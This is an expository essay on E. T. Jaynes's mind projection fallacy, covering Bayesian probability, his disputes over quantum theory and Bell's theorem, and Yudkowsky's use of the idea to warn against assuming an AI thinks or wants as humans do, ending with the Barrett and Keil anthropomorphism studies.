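# The mind projection fallacy, from E. T. Jaynes's probability theory to warnings about AI

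## What Jaynes meant by the mind projection fallacy

The mind projection fallacy is the error of treating something that exists only in one's own mind, such as a belief, an image or a gap in knowledge, as a property of the world. The American physicist Edwin T. Jaynes (1922–1998) named the error in the late 1980s, while arguing that probabilities describe what people know rather than how things are. The term has since spread well beyond probability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of artificial intelligence, used it to warn against assuming that an AI will think or want as humans do.

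People tend to use the name "mind projection fallacy" for three different claims, and each needs its own defence. The first is that a person's knowledge of a thing differs from the thing itself, which is close to a truism. The second is that all probability describes a state of knowledge, which many physicists and philosophers reject. The third is that nobody should presume an AI to be humanlike. This is a claim about a particular kind of machine, and no theory of probability settles it.

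### Jaynes and the two views of probability

Jaynes earned his doctorate at Princeton in 1950, worked at Stanford until 1960, and then moved to Washington University in St. Louis, retiring in 1992. According to the publisher's notice in his *Probability Theory* (2003), he recast statistical mechanics, which explains heat and pressure by the motion of molecules, as a problem in inference while at Stanford. *Honesty in Inference* (2004), American Scientist's review of that book, describes him as best known for championing the principle of maximum entropy. Under this principle, a reasoner should choose the probability distribution that fits what they know and otherwise leaves them as uncertain as possible, because any other would imply more than they know.

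Two views of probability competed throughout Jaynes's career. Frequentists define a probability as the long-run proportion of an outcome in repeated trials. For them, "the probability of heads is one-half" describes what would happen if someone tossed the coin a very large number of times, so the one-half looks like an attribute of the coin. Bayesians use a probability to express how strongly given information supports a claim, so for them the same sentence means that the speaker has no reason to expect heads over tails. A Bayesian probability can therefore change when somebody learns something, as American Scientist points out, even though the coin stays the same.

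Jaynes did not intend this as a licence to believe anything. In a review of his book *Probability Theory*, Baierlein (2004) placed him in what he called the "objective degree-of-belief" school, which holds that people with the same information must assign the same probability, whatever their temperaments or hopes, though people with different information may properly disagree. To keep temperament out of the reasoning, Jaynes imagined programming a robot that had to represent degrees of plausibility by real numbers, agree qualitatively with common sense, and reason consistently. From those requirements he derived the ordinary rules of probability, such as the product rule, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), without mentioning randomness or repeated trials.

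### Statements about knowledge and statements about the world

An epistemic statement is about what someone knows, and an ontological statement is about what exists. In *Clearing Up Mysteries*, Jaynes placed the laws of physics at the ontological level, where they describe causes in the world, and probability theory at the epistemic level, where it describes human inferences. He regarded a frequency as a fact about the world that people measure or estimate, and a probability as something they assign to represent a state of knowledge. He accepted that coins land heads about half the time, but he objected to treating the probability of one-half that someone assigns to the next toss as that same fact.

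Ordinary grammar makes ontological and epistemic statements easy to confuse. The reading notes *Jaynes' Probability Theory* (2020) cite an example from a comment Jaynes made on his first chapter. "There is noise in the room" is ontological because it asserts that something physical is present. "The room is noisy" has the same form as "the room is square", but it is epistemic because it reports how the room strikes the speaker. Jaynes noted that Turkish uses different words for the two meanings. Statisticians' vocabulary bothered him for the same reason. He thought people who used phrases such as "random variable" and "stochastic process" (a process governed by chance) were treating randomness as a property like mass or length.

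The distinction also affects how to interpret a failed prediction. A Bayesian calculation yields the best prediction available from certain information, but that information may leave out relevant factors. People discover these missing factors when predictions fail. Someone who mistook the calculation for a description of the world would throw out the method instead, which Jaynes compared to disconnecting a fire alarm because the bell keeps ringing.

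### How the fallacy got its name

Jaynes (1990), in *Probability Theory as Logic*, dated the idea to late 1987, after some forty years of vague unease. The unease began when, as an undergraduate, he met the argument that because people cannot tell two identical particles apart, the particles behave differently than they would if people could. To Jaynes, this implied that physicists could move matter by thought. He later heard J. Robert Oppenheimer give the same argument at Berkeley and was too intimidated to object. (Experiments support the special rules for identical particles regardless of this argument.) Jaynes explained the long delay by saying that people reason clearly only when they have symbols for their concepts, "but this error had no name."

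Jaynes presented the name in his opening talk at a 1988 workshop at St John's College, Cambridge, printed the following year as *Clearing Up Mysteries*. *Mind Projection* (2018), a chapter in a handbook of fallacies, correctly traces the term to that paper. He treated the idea more fully in a talk at Dartmouth College on 14 August 1989, which became the 1990 paper. Many readers met the term later, in the textbook *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science*. According to the preface to a partial draft, Jaynes's *Probability Theory* (1996), the book had been growing since a series of lectures at Stanford in 1956. The manuscript had what American Scientist calls "cult status" online before Jaynes died. His former student G. Larry Bretthorst edited the unfinished text, and Cambridge University Press published it in 2003.

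### The projector and the two forms of the error

The name comes from the cinema, where a projector makes marks on a small strip of film look like real objects moving across a large screen. In the same way, Jaynes wrote, people feel an "ego-driven temptation to project our private thoughts out onto the real world". The comparison is imperfect because a cinema audience knows about the projector, while people who commit the fallacy have forgotten that they are projecting.

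Jaynes, in *Probability Theory as Logic*, distinguished two forms:

- (A) My own imagination → a real property of Nature.
- (B) My own ignorance → Nature is indeterminate.

In form (A), a person invents something to explain what they see and then believes it really exists. Jaynes's oldest example was belief in gods who control the weather. He exempted scientific hypotheses, which are also products of imagination, because scientists treat them as provisional and are ready to reject a hundred of them to find the right one.

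In form (B), a person admits that they do not know what determines an outcome, and then concludes that nothing does. Jaynes thought this form arose from quantum theory, but he illustrated it without quantum physics. One could write a hundred different computer programs that produce random-looking output, each following a fixed rule under which the times of past events completely determine the time of the next. An observer who did not know the rule would have almost no chance of discovering it by collecting more output, and would be mistaken if they concluded that there was no rule. Failing to find a pattern does not show that there is none, and Jaynes inferred that no statistical test could ever establish the absence of a cause.

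Jaynes's best example of form (A) is an exchange with the mathematician Mark Kac. Kac was trying to justify the Boltzmann equation, which describes how a gas changes over time. In a simplified model, he could derive something like it only by assuming that the probability distribution for all the molecules together "factorized" into a product of separate distributions, one per molecule. He asked why nature should prepare such a strange distribution at the start. Jaynes replied, "Nature does not prepare distributions, factorized or otherwise; she prepares states," and Kac thought he was joking.

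The reply was serious. In the classical physics that Boltzmann used, each molecule in a gas has one position and one velocity at any moment, and these together make up the gas's state. The distribution describes how much somebody knows about that state. If it factorizes, a person who learns where one molecule is learns nothing about where the others are. But when molecules push on each other, the position of one does give information about the positions of its neighbours. Jaynes accepted Kac's mathematics but drew a different conclusion from it. He argued that the Boltzmann equation leaves out relevant information, and that the non-factorized distributions of the physicist J. Willard Gibbs, which include it, give better predictions.

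Kac could have accepted that nature prepares only states and still asked why the actual states of gases are such that a factorized distribution often predicts them well. Jaynes generally answered puzzles of this kind by counting states. The overwhelming majority of the states compatible with what an experimenter can measure about a gas lead to the same large-scale behaviour, so there is no special preparation to explain. Physics can address this version of the question because it is about states, whether or not Jaynes's answer satisfies everyone.

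### The urn

Jaynes's main argument against reading probabilities as physical influences uses an urn of coloured balls. He stated it for any number of balls. For example, the urn might hold three red balls and two white, and a blindfolded person takes out two, one after the other, without putting the first back.

The chance that the first ball is red is 3/5. If it is red, two red and two white balls remain, and the chance of red on the second draw falls to 1/2. Jaynes granted that the probability does follow a physical influence here, because the first draw changed the contents of the urn.

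In the reverse case, the person puts the first ball in a pocket unseen, looks at the second, and finds it red. The chance that the ball in the pocket is red is now 1/2. There are 5 × 4 = 20 equally likely ways to draw two balls in order. Six give red then red, six red then white, six white then red, and two white then white. The second ball is red in twelve of the twenty, and the first is also red in six of those twelve. Someone who thinks that a conditional probability (the probability of one thing given another) must express a physical influence may wrongly answer 3/5 again, reasoning that the second draw cannot alter the first.

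| What the person knows about the second ball | Chance that the first is red |
|---|---|
| Nobody has drawn it yet | 3/5 |
| Somebody has drawn it, colour unseen | 3/5 |
| It is red | 1/2 |
| It is white | 3/4 |

The ball in the pocket is the same ball in every row. If the urn had held only one red ball and that ball was drawn second, we could be certain that the first ball was white.

In ordinary logic, too, one thing can imply another without causing it. Jaynes's example in *Probability Theory* is rain that starts by 10 a.m., which implies clouds before ten but does not cause them. The contrapositive also holds, so a cloudless sky before ten implies no rain by ten. Anyone who read "implies" as "physically causes" would have to accept absurd causes.

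Jaynes applied this kind of backward reasoning to a real problem in physics, the spreading of sugar dissolved in water. Sugar drifts from where it is dense to where it is thin. The water knocks each molecule about equally in all directions, so someone who knows only where a molecule is now must predict an average drift of zero. Jaynes asked instead where the molecule had probably come from. More molecules were on the dense side a moment ago, so the molecule is more likely to have come from there, and its estimated velocity therefore points toward the thin side. Using Bayes' theorem, the rule for reversing a conditional probability, Jaynes turned this argument into a derivation of Einstein's formula for the diffusion coefficient, D = (δx)²/2τ, where (δx)² is the expected squared displacement in a time τ. The uneven density is a physical fact, but knowing about it changes only a person's estimate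 of how the molecules are moving.

### Ten clicks in ten seconds

The urn example might suggest that the effect depends on using up a small stock of balls. A second example, from Jaynes's 1990 paper, rules this out. Suppose a detector clicks irregularly but at a steady average rate, and that for anyone who knows the rate, clicks in one period give no information about clicks in another.

A person who knows only that the rate is one click per second should expect three clicks in the first three seconds. A Poisson distribution describes their uncertainty about the count. Its variance (the average squared distance from the mean) equals its mean, so the variance is also 3.

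Then the person learns that the detector clicked ten times in the first ten seconds. Each click had a 3/10 chance of falling in the first three seconds, independently of the others. The number of clicks in those three seconds therefore follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in ten tosses of a biased coin. Its mean is 10 × 0.3 = 3, and its variance is 10 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 2.1. The best guess is still three, but the uncertainty around it has shrunk.

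The odd thing is what has dropped out. For n clicks in T seconds, the probability that k of them fell in the first t seconds is

C(n, k) × (t/T)^k × (1 − t/T)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k clicks from n. The rate appears nowhere in it. Had the detector clicked twenty times, the person should expect six clicks in the first three seconds, even if they were certain that the underlying rate was one per second. Nor does it matter if they have no idea of the rate, provided it was steady. Yet on the conventional account the rate is the only physical cause at work. For predicting later clicks, knowing the rate makes the earlier clicks irrelevant; for working out when past clicks fell, knowing the total makes the rate irrelevant. What bears on a conclusion and what brings an event about are different things, and Jaynes could hardly have separated them more cleanly.

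A frequentist can accept every number so far. If someone repeats the urn draw thousands of times, the first ball will be red in about half of the runs in which the second is red. Jaynes foresaw the complaint that he was "still using the same old equations" and agreed that he was. So the examples refute the belief that a conditional probability always measures a physical influence, but not the view that probabilities are long-run proportions.

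The two schools do disagree about some data, and Jaynes blamed the fallacy for that too. In one example, two medical researchers each treat 100 patients and cure 70. One planned from the start to stop at 100, while the other planned to continue until the data showed a cure rate definitely above 60 per cent. Conventional statistics can give different conclusions for these identical results because it counts different quantities as "random" in the two experiments. Jaynes found it absurd that a researcher's private intentions should alter what the data show. A frequentist can reply, without projecting anything onto the world, that a plan to stop at a favourable moment changes how often such trials would mislead people over many repetitions, which is a fact about the procedure. Calling one side's view a mind projection fallacy therefore does not settle the dispute.

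The examples also don't settle whether some probabilities are physical as well as epistemic. In the urn example, the ball in the pocket has a definite colour, even if we don't know it. The clicks are a harder case. If they come from radioactive atoms, a rate of one per second looks like a fact about the sample, as much as its weight is, and the calculation above doesn't show whether anything makes a particular atom decay at a particular moment. Jaynes's hundred programs show that random-looking data cannot rule out a cause, but the data cannot prove that there is one either.

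## Whether chance is ever a property of the world

Jaynes believed that something always determines an outcome, and that a probability only measures somebody's ignorance of it. Yudkowsky defended the same view in a 2008 essay, *Probability is in the Mind*, with examples involving a coin, a robot and four playing cards.

In an example from Yudkowsky's essay, someone tells you that a coin is biased, but not which way or by how much. You toss it and cover it with your hand. The frequentist refuses to call the probability of heads 0.5, because a biased coin could have any long-run proportion of heads except 0.5. The Bayesian calls it 0.5, having no more reason to expect heads than tails.

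Yudkowsky argued that a coin toss has no "real probability" of heads. He imagined a machine, of the kind a frequentist might prefer, that tosses coins over and over and gets heads half the time. A robot with sharp eyes and a good grasp of physics could perhaps watch the machine prepare each toss and predict the result with 90 per cent accuracy. The robot knows more about the toss than a human spectator does, and each has a probability that suits what they know.

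In the card puzzle, someone draws two cards from a four-card pack containing the aces and twos of spades and hearts. The six possible hands are equally likely.

| Hand | "Do you have at least one ace?" | "Do you have the ace of spades?" |
|---|---|---|
| Ace of spades, ace of hearts | Yes | Yes |
| Ace of spades, two of spades | Yes | Yes |
| Ace of spades, two of hearts | Yes | Yes |
| Ace of hearts, two of spades | Yes | No |
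| Ace of hearts, two of hearts | Yes | No |
| Two of spades, two of hearts | No | No |

If the holder, when asked, confirms having at least one ace, five hands remain and one of them is a pair of aces, so the chance of a pair is 1/5. If the holder is asked about the ace of spades and confirms having it, three hands remain and the chance is 1/3. The same is true for the ace of hearts. This looks like a paradox, since anyone with an ace must have one or the other.

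The paradox goes away if the probability describes what the questioner knows rather than the cards themselves. The two answers rule out different hands, so they give the questioner different information. The probability also depends on how the player came to say "I have the ace of spades." Suppose a player with at least one ace has to name one, and tosses a coin to choose if she has both. If she names spades, the chance that she has both aces is 1/5, because a player with both would have named hearts half the time.

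As with Jaynes's urn, a frequentist can accept all the numbers in the card puzzle. In each of Yudkowsky's examples there was more to find out, because the person holding the cards could see them and the robot could see how the machine was about to throw. The examples don't show that there is always more to find out.

### Chances that no robot could improve on

A radium atom has a probability of roughly 0.0004 of decaying within a year, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives as a typical probability claim. Nobody has found any difference between a radium atom that will decay tomorrow and one that will last a thousand years, and standard quantum theory includes none. If there is no difference, a robot that knew everything about the atom would still assign that probability, so the probability seems to be a fact about the atom.

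On one account of objective chance, which Karl Popper championed, a chance is a propensity, meaning a tendency of a physical set-up to produce a certain outcome. A propensity exists even if the experiment is run only once. Jaynes thought the urn example refuted Popper's theory, because a later draw cannot tend to produce an earlier result. That is a good objection to the view that all probabilities are propensities, but not to the view that only some are.

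The philosopher David Lewis was one of these. Lewis (1980), in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, agreed that probability measures reasonable belief, which he called credence, but said that people who think so "need not make war against other conceptions of probability". He wanted objective chance as well, and connected the two with a rule that he named the Principal Principle:

C(H | X and E) = x.

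Here H is some outcome, such as heads at noon, X is the proposition that the chance of H is x, E is any other admissible evidence, and C is a reasonable person's credence before they have any evidence. A person who is sure that the chance of heads is 50 per cent should believe in heads to degree 50 per cent. If they learn that the coin landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses, and somehow remain sure that the chance is 50 per cent, their credence should stay at 50 per cent, because past tosses are evidence about the next one only insofar as they show what the chance is. The rule does not apply if they hear from a witness who saw the coin land, because that report is direct evidence of the outcome and therefore inadmissible.

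People are seldom sure of a chance. In Lewis's example, someone gives 27 per cent credence to the chance of heads being 50 per cent, 22 per cent to its being 35 per cent, and 51 per cent to its being 80 per cent. Their credence in heads should be the weighted average:

0.27 × 0.50 + 0.22 × 0.35 + 0.51 × 0.80 = 0.62.

The same calculation resolves most of the dispute in Yudkowsky's argument about the biased coin. Suppose you think the chance of heads is equally likely to be 70 per cent or 30 per cent. Your credence in heads should then be 50 per cent, although you are certain that the chance is not. The Bayesian and the frequentist are both right, because the Bayesian is describing your credence and the frequentist is describing the coin.

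Lewis could also deal with the urn, because on his account chances change with time. A person entering a maze at 11:00 may have a 42 per cent chance of reaching the centre by noon. The chance falls to 26 per cent after some bad turns, and stays at 100 per cent once they arrive. By the same reasoning, the chance that the ball in the pocket is red is now either 0 or 1, so the 1/2 that Jaynes calculated is a credence.

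So a person can use Bayesian reasoning throughout and still believe in objective chances, but Lewis's principle doesn't prove that they exist. He wrote that "like it or not, we have this concept", but people have had concepts of many things that turned out not to exist. Jaynes would have said that beliefs about a coin's "chance" are really beliefs about its shape and how people throw it. To say the same about a radium atom's chance of decaying, he had to assume hidden causes, which meant challenging quantum theory.

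### Jaynes against Bohr and Bell

Under the Copenhagen interpretation, which Jaynes identified with Niels Bohr, a quantum state is a complete description of a system even when it yields only probabilities, and nobody can ever know more about the system. Jaynes thought this mistook human ignorance for indeterminacy in nature, which he called form (B) of the mind projection fallacy. He wrote that the theory scrambles physical causes and human inferences "into a nasty omelette".

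Jaynes thought Bohr was right about what people can predict from their information, and that Einstein, who called quantum theory incomplete, was right about what exists. But he objected that Bohr had turned the limits of the theory's predictions into limits on what anyone could ever measure, without a good reason.

In 1935 Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen described two particles that interact and then fly far apart. An experimenter who measures one can predict with certainty the result of measuring the other, before any signal could pass between them. The three physicists inferred that the distant particle must already have had the measured property. In 1964 the physicist John Bell worked out what would follow if hidden facts of this kind explained the results.

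In Bell's set-up, an experimenter at each of two distant stations chooses an angle, a or b, and finds that a particle's spin is "up" or "down" along it. Call the results A and B, and let λ stand for all the hidden facts about the pair. Bell assumed that

P(A, B | a, b, λ) = P(A | a, λ) × P(B | b, λ).

Jaynes objected that the product rule actually gives

P(A, B | a, b, λ) = P(A | B, a, b, λ) × P(B | a, b, λ),

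where the probability of A still depends on B. He thought that Bell had dropped B because he mistook a logical dependence for a causal one. The result at one station may tell us something about the other without affecting it, just as the second ball tells us about the first. In that case all that outruns light is an inference.

He also accused Bell of ignoring time. If each spin switched rapidly between up and down, the exact moment of measurement would determine the result, and the quantum probability of "up" would be the fraction of time the spin spends up.

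### Why Bell could leave B out

Jaynes's equation is true of any events. Potvin (2004) pointed out in *Influence and Inference in Bell's Theorem* that Bell's equation is a special case of it. The extra information in Bell's equation comes from physics. Similarly, the general rule for three dice allows each result to depend on the others, but anyone who knows that the player shook them thoroughly can drop the dependence without making a mistake in probability.

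Bell was entitled to drop B because of what λ means. The statistician Richard Gill, in *Time, Finite Statistics, and Bell's Fifth Position* (2003), explained this with pairs of identical dice. Half of the pairs have only the numbers 1 to 3 on their faces, and the other half only 4 to 6. Someone sends one die of a pair to Amsterdam and the other to Baghdad. If the Amsterdam die shows a 5, we learn that Baghdad will get a 4, 5 or 6. But if we already knew which type of pair it was, we would learn nothing new about Baghdad from the 5.

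The same is true of the urn. If λ is the full state of affairs, it includes the colour of the ball in the pocket, so someone who knows λ learns nothing about that ball by looking at another. Bell allowed inference from B to A, but only through λ. If B still helps to predict A for someone who knows λ and both settings, the particles' shared past does not explain the correlation.

A defender of Jaynes could reply that Bell's equation assumes more than locality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bell's Theorem* (2004), locality implies only that the setting at one station makes no difference to the probabilities at the other. To drop the distant result from the equation as well, Bell also needed the common-cause principle, which says that if two things are correlated and neither influences the other, some shared cause accounts for the correlation. *On Bell-Like Inequalities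 for Testing Local Realism* (2014) distinguishes a crude reading of Jaynes, in which he accuses Bell of a mistake in probability, from a subtler one, in which he doubts that the equation expresses locality. The subtler reading is defensible. But giving up the common-cause principle means accepting correlations that nothing explains, which is hard to square with Jaynes's complaint that the Copenhagen interpretation forbade people to ask what is really happening.

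### The limit of 2

Bell's assumption leads to a limit that experimenters can test. Give each station two possible settings, a and a′ at one and b and b′ at the other, and score "up" as +1 and "down" as −1. In the simplest case λ fixes what the result would be at every setting. Call these results A, A′, B and B′. Then

AB + AB′ + A′B − A′B′ = A(B + B′) + A′(B − B′).

B and B′ are either equal or opposite, so one bracket is 0 and the other is +2 or −2. The total for any pair of particles is +2 or −2, so S, the average over many pairs, must lie between −2 and +2. The limit is the same if λ fixes only probabilities. This limit is called the CHSH inequality, after John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt. Since nobody can use both settings at once, experimenters estimate each of the four averages from different pairs, which is valid only if the choice of settings is independent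 of λ.

Quantum theory predicts that the average product of the two results is minus the cosine of the angle between the settings. The experimenters can choose settings that are 45° apart in three of the four combinations and 135° apart in the fourth. The first three averages are then each about −0.71 and the fourth is about +0.71, so S is about −2.83. Its size, 2√2, is the largest that quantum theory allows.

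Jaynes's switching spins cannot exceed 2 either. At the Cambridge meeting where Jaynes gave his paper, the physicist Steve Gull presented a proof that two separate computers cannot reproduce the quantum results. Jaynes saw that this was serious and asked for a year to look for hidden assumptions. Gill later filled a gap in the proof in *Gull's theorem revisited* (2020), and remarked that physicists may interpret the probabilities in either a Bayesian or a frequentist way.

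In Gill's 2003 version of the challenge, the only restriction on Jaynes's side is that each computer must give its answer before it learns the other's setting. The computers can have synchronised clocks, and between trials they can exchange any information and their owner can even reprogram them. Even so, the probability of reaching the quantum value by luck in 15,000 trials is below 10⁻³².

Early Bell tests left loopholes. Either a signal could have passed between the stations in time to affect the results, or the detectors missed so many particles that the rest might have been unrepresentative. In *Experimental loophole-free violation of a Bell inequality using entangled electron spins*, Hensen, Bernien and colleagues (2015) closed both loopholes, using electrons in diamonds 1.3 kilometres apart. In 245 trials they found S = 2.42 ± 0.20. A local theory would produce a result at least that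 extreme with a probability of at most 0.039, so the evidence against such theories was suggestive but not overwhelming. In *Loophole-free Bell inequality violation with superconducting circuits*, Storz, Schär and colleagues (2023) ran more than a million trials. They found a smaller S, 2.0747 ± 0.0033, but the uncertainty was so low that the corresponding probability was below 10⁻¹⁰⁸.

### What the experiments leave standing

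These results rule out the local hidden causes that Jaynes hoped for, unless one of the background assumptions fails. A few physicists still dispute this. *Are Bell's conditions for local realism general enough?* (2026) argues that a broader definition of local realism would let classical models exceed the limit, though it grants that most academics consider the matter closed. Another proposed way around the limit adds hidden variables to the measuring devices, but Gill (2022) showed in *Bell's theorem is an exercise in the statistical theory of causality* that the limit still applies as long as these variables depend only on the local setting.

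Bell's theorem is compatible with determinism. As Norsen (2007) stressed in *J.S. Bell's Concept of Local Causality*, Bell himself thought the theorem showed a conflict between quantum predictions and local causality, though textbooks often present it as a refutation of hidden variables. Bell knew of a hidden-variable theory that worked, David Bohm's, in which particles always have definite positions and move deterministically. Probabilities come in only because nobody knows exactly where the particles started, so they describe ignorance, as Jaynes wanted. But in Bohm's theory a setting at one station can instantly affect a result at the other, the sort of influence that Jaynes had mocked as "psychokinesis".

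Bohm's theory would not let a robot predict outcomes better than the quantum probabilities do, either. Myrvold, Genovese and Shimony (2024), in *Notes to Bell's Theorem*, explain that if people cannot use the hidden influence to send signals, they also cannot know enough about the particles to improve on those probabilities. Everyone would always be equally ignorant, and in practice a probability that reflects such ignorance is very hard to tell from an objective chance.

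The many-worlds interpretation keeps determinism by holding that every possible outcome of a measurement occurs, each in a separate world. Bell had assumed that only one does. O'Connor, an admirer of Jaynes, favours many-worlds in his reassessment of Jaynes's work, *Clearing Up "Clearing Up Mysteries"* (2015). He credits Jaynes with seeing that Bell's theorem does not require action at a distance, but says Jaynes was wrong to hope for a classical explanation. O'Connor would like to treat the probabilities in many-worlds as epistemic, though he admits it is still a mystery why observers see the probabilities they do.

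Other physicists have altered quantum theory so that its wave function, the mathematical representation of the quantum state, occasionally collapses at random. If they are right, chance is part of the basic laws. Violations of the CHSH limit are compatible with this too, so they do not settle whether chance is real.

It is therefore a fallacy to argue that an event has no cause because nobody can find one, even if the conclusion happens to be true. But the belief in objective chance is not itself a fallacy. A physicist can hold it because the best theory of radioactive decay includes objective chance and predicts extremely well. That physicist may be mistaken, but has not confused a gap in knowledge with a feature of the world. Jaynes could not infer from "ignorance is in the mind" that "there is always something to be ignorant of". He exempted scientific hypotheses from his form (A), and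 objective chance deserves the same exemption if it is held as provisionally as any other hypothesis.

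## How Yudkowsky applied the idea to other minds and to AI

In the 1990 paper that set out the two forms of the fallacy, Jaynes complained that artificial intelligence researchers refused to use Bayesian probability. Peter Cheeseman had urged them to use it in an eight-page article in 1988. By Jaynes's count, 26 authors answered with 62 pages of criticism, and Cheeseman took another 14 pages to reply. One critic objected that Bayesian methods do not tell anyone how to think of a hypothesis, which Jaynes compared to criticising a computer because it will not push its own button. When another objected that people often reason differently, Jaynes agreed that they do, "particularly in AI". He never warned that people would mistake machines for humans.

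Jaynes was just as scornful of "confidence factors", numbers from 0 to 100 that rate the certainty of a program's conclusions. Dan Shafer, who explained them in a 1989 article, insisted they were not probabilities, because he took a probability to describe how common an attribute is in a group. Jaynes saw this as the same "mental hangup" he had met in Mark Kac, an inability to think of a probability as applying to a single case.

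Shafer wanted to combine two propositions, that a patient's temperature is above 101 and that the patient has been resting for an hour, to conclude that the patient has a fever. He listed three popular rules for combining the two confidence factors (take the smaller, multiply them, or average them) and praised a program called GURU for offering seven. Jaynes replied that no such rule can work without asking how resting bears on temperature. Suppose that 50 of 100 patients are hot and 50 have been resting, but most of the hot ones have been exercising, so that only 10 are both hot and rested. For a patient about whom we know nothing else, taking the smaller number gives 50, averaging gives 50 and multiplying gives 25. The product rule gives the right answer:

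P(hot and rested) = P(rested) × P(hot given rested) = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

Jaynes predicted that AI would "continue to stumble about" until its researchers returned to Bayesian probability. So he saw the fallacy as a mistake that AI researchers made about probability, and did not apply the idea to what an AI might want.

### The alien and the torn dress

Yudkowsky had been writing about the differences between human and AI psychology since *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). He connected Jaynes's term to that subject in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky, 2006), a book chapter whose draft is dated 31 August 2006. Oxford University Press published the chapter two years later in *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Many readers know his use of the term from a blog post of 11 March 2008.

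The draft's example is the covers of old science fiction magazines, on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. An insect-like alien with a wholly different evolutionary history would have no reason to desire a human woman. Yudkowsky thought the artists had probably never considered the alien's mind, and he doubted that they had reasoned from an assumption that all minds are alike. In his account, the woman looked attractive to them, as if that were simply a fact about her, so it seemed natural that the alien would want her.

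The blog post *Mind Projection Fallacy* explains how this could happen. Attractiveness is a relation between an observer and the person observed. Write A(x, w) for how attractive an observer x finds a woman w. The artist, h, finds the woman attractive, so A(h, w) is high. Nearly everyone whose tastes the artist has had to think about is human, so keeping track of x seldom matters, and the artist's mind shortens A(h, w) to A(w). That looks like a fact about the woman, as her height is. Yudkowsky wrote it in programming notation as Woman.sexiness, next to Woman.height. When the artist adds an alien to the picture, A(w) is still high, and because it doesn't include an observer, nothing prompts the artist to consider A(alien, w), the only quantity that could explain the alien's behaviour.

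This is close to Jaynes's example of the noisy room. "She is attractive" has the same grammar as "she is tall", but it describes how she strikes somebody. The cover fits less well with the definition in Yudkowsky's draft, "confusing states of knowledge with properties of objects", because finding someone attractive is not a state of knowledge. By 2008 he had a wider definition, "projecting your own mind's properties into the external world", which the cover fits easily.

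The wider definition also covered some doubtful cases. The post lists Immanuel Kant's claim that space is flat by its nature as another instance of the fallacy. In a second discussion of the post on LessWrong, the forum that now hosts Yudkowsky's posts, a reader objected that Kant had done the opposite. Kant argued that space was part of how the mind represents things, so if anything he was saying that other people were projecting.

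### How a defence brings the assumption back

Pointing out the mistake does not always remove it. In the 2006 draft, Yudkowsky imagined telling the illustrator that a giant male bug would more likely desire giant female bugs. The illustrator replies that the alien may start out liking hard exoskeletons, but will notice that human women have softer, nicer skin once it meets them. With advanced technology, the illustrator adds, the alien will then re-engineer itself to prefer soft skin.

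Yudkowsky called this a "fallacy-at-one-remove" because the illustrator now presents the human preference as something the alien works out for itself. An advanced alien might well be able to change its tastes, but an alien that likes exoskeletons has no reason to want to. The word "nicer" again reflects the human observer's taste. Yudkowsky added that the more steps an argument has, the more chances there are to make the assumption unnoticed, and that someone who starts from the conclusion and looks for neutral-sounding reasons is rationalising anyway. A later post, *Humans in Funny Suits*, parodies such reasons by suggesting that aliens in films have noses because nobody would want to mate with something that had no face.

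People can defend the hope of a kindly AI in the same way. They may grant that a machine could start out indifferent to human beings, but say that it will see that kindness is better as it grows more intelligent. That depends on what "better" means to the machine, and they have assumed that it judges by a standard that favors kindness.

### Why people consult their own minds

Anthropomorphism means attributing human characteristics to something that is not human, and it is a mistake only where the attribution is unwarranted. Yudkowsky began his explanation of it with how people predict one another. They put themselves in the other person's place, which works because human minds are built alike. He argued for this similarity from genetics. Suppose a complex adaptation needs ten genes, and half the population carries each gene, independently of the others. Then only (1/2)¹⁰ of the population,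 or one individual in 1,024, has the whole adaptation, and natural selection can barely act on it. Complex machinery, such as a robin's wings, can therefore evolve in a sexually reproducing species only if nearly every member has all the parts, though details such as the smoothness of the feathers can vary.

Someone who asks "what would I do?" to predict another human is using a brain very similar to that person's. The same similarity can't be assumed with an AI, which does not share our genes, and Yudkowsky pictured human minds as a tiny region in a vast space of possible ones. Yet out of the same habit, people who know only that a thing is "an intelligence" still feel able to predict what it will do. Yudkowsky thought this helped explain why AI researchers had so often promised too much. His greater fear was that they would build a powerful system while vaguely expecting it to be friendly.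 He thought people could survive not knowing how to make an AI friendly if they recognized their ignorance, and that catastrophe would come from mistakenly believing they had succeeded.

### What people remember about a supercomputer

Yudkowsky cited a psychology experiment about God as evidence that people do this without noticing. In *Conceptualizing a Nonnatural Entity*, Barrett and Keil (1996) asked university students to assume that God exists and answer a questionnaire about God's properties. Of the 18 students in the first study, 94 per cent agreed that God knows everything and can do several mental activities at once. The students also listened to eight short stories and then judged whether particular statements had appeared in them. In one story, a boy trapped in a river prays for help while God is answering another prayer elsewhere in the world, and God soon moves the rock that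 holds the boy's leg. A test statement said that God had just finished answering the other prayer. The story did not say this, so anyone who remembered it that way had given God a human limit.

The students were right about 86.2 per cent of the ordinary facts in the stories, but only 38.8 per cent of the statements about God. Although they had said that God could attend to everything at once, they remembered God in the stories as attending to one thing at a time.

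Another 15 students heard nearly the same stories about Uncomp, a fictional supercomputer of the year 4093. Its tiny sensors and effectors cover every square centimetre of the earth, so it can act in many places at once and never moves. All but one got full marks on a quiz about this description. Even so, some remembered Uncomp moving, and the students were right about only 49.1 per cent of the statements that gave it human limits, compared with 81.5 per cent of the ordinary facts.

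Yudkowsky concluded that people who consciously believe an AI to be unlike a human still picture it as human. The Uncomp result is weaker support for this than it looks, because a student who guessed at every yes-or-no question would also score about 50 per cent. The scores for God were significantly below 50 per cent, so guessing cannot explain them.

In a second study, which Yudkowsky did not mention, new groups of students had the printed stories in front of them and no time limit. One group read about three invented beings with God-like powers, called Mog, Beebo and Swek, and could look back at a description of those powers at any time. The table gives accuracy on the statements about human limits as a percentage of accuracy on ordinary facts, so someone who did equally well on both would score 100.

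| Main character | How students took in the story | Score |
|---|---|---|
| God | Heard it once | 45.1 |
| Uncomp | Heard it once, after hearing a description | 59.9 |
| Superman | Read it, with the text at hand | 46.1 |
| God, with an instruction to think of God as "radically different from a human" | Read it, with the text at hand | 55.9 |
| God | Read it, with the text at hand | 62.2 |
| God, after a survey about God's properties | Read it, with the text at hand | 76.6 |
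| Mog, Beebo and Swek | Read it, with the text and a description at hand | 92.5 |

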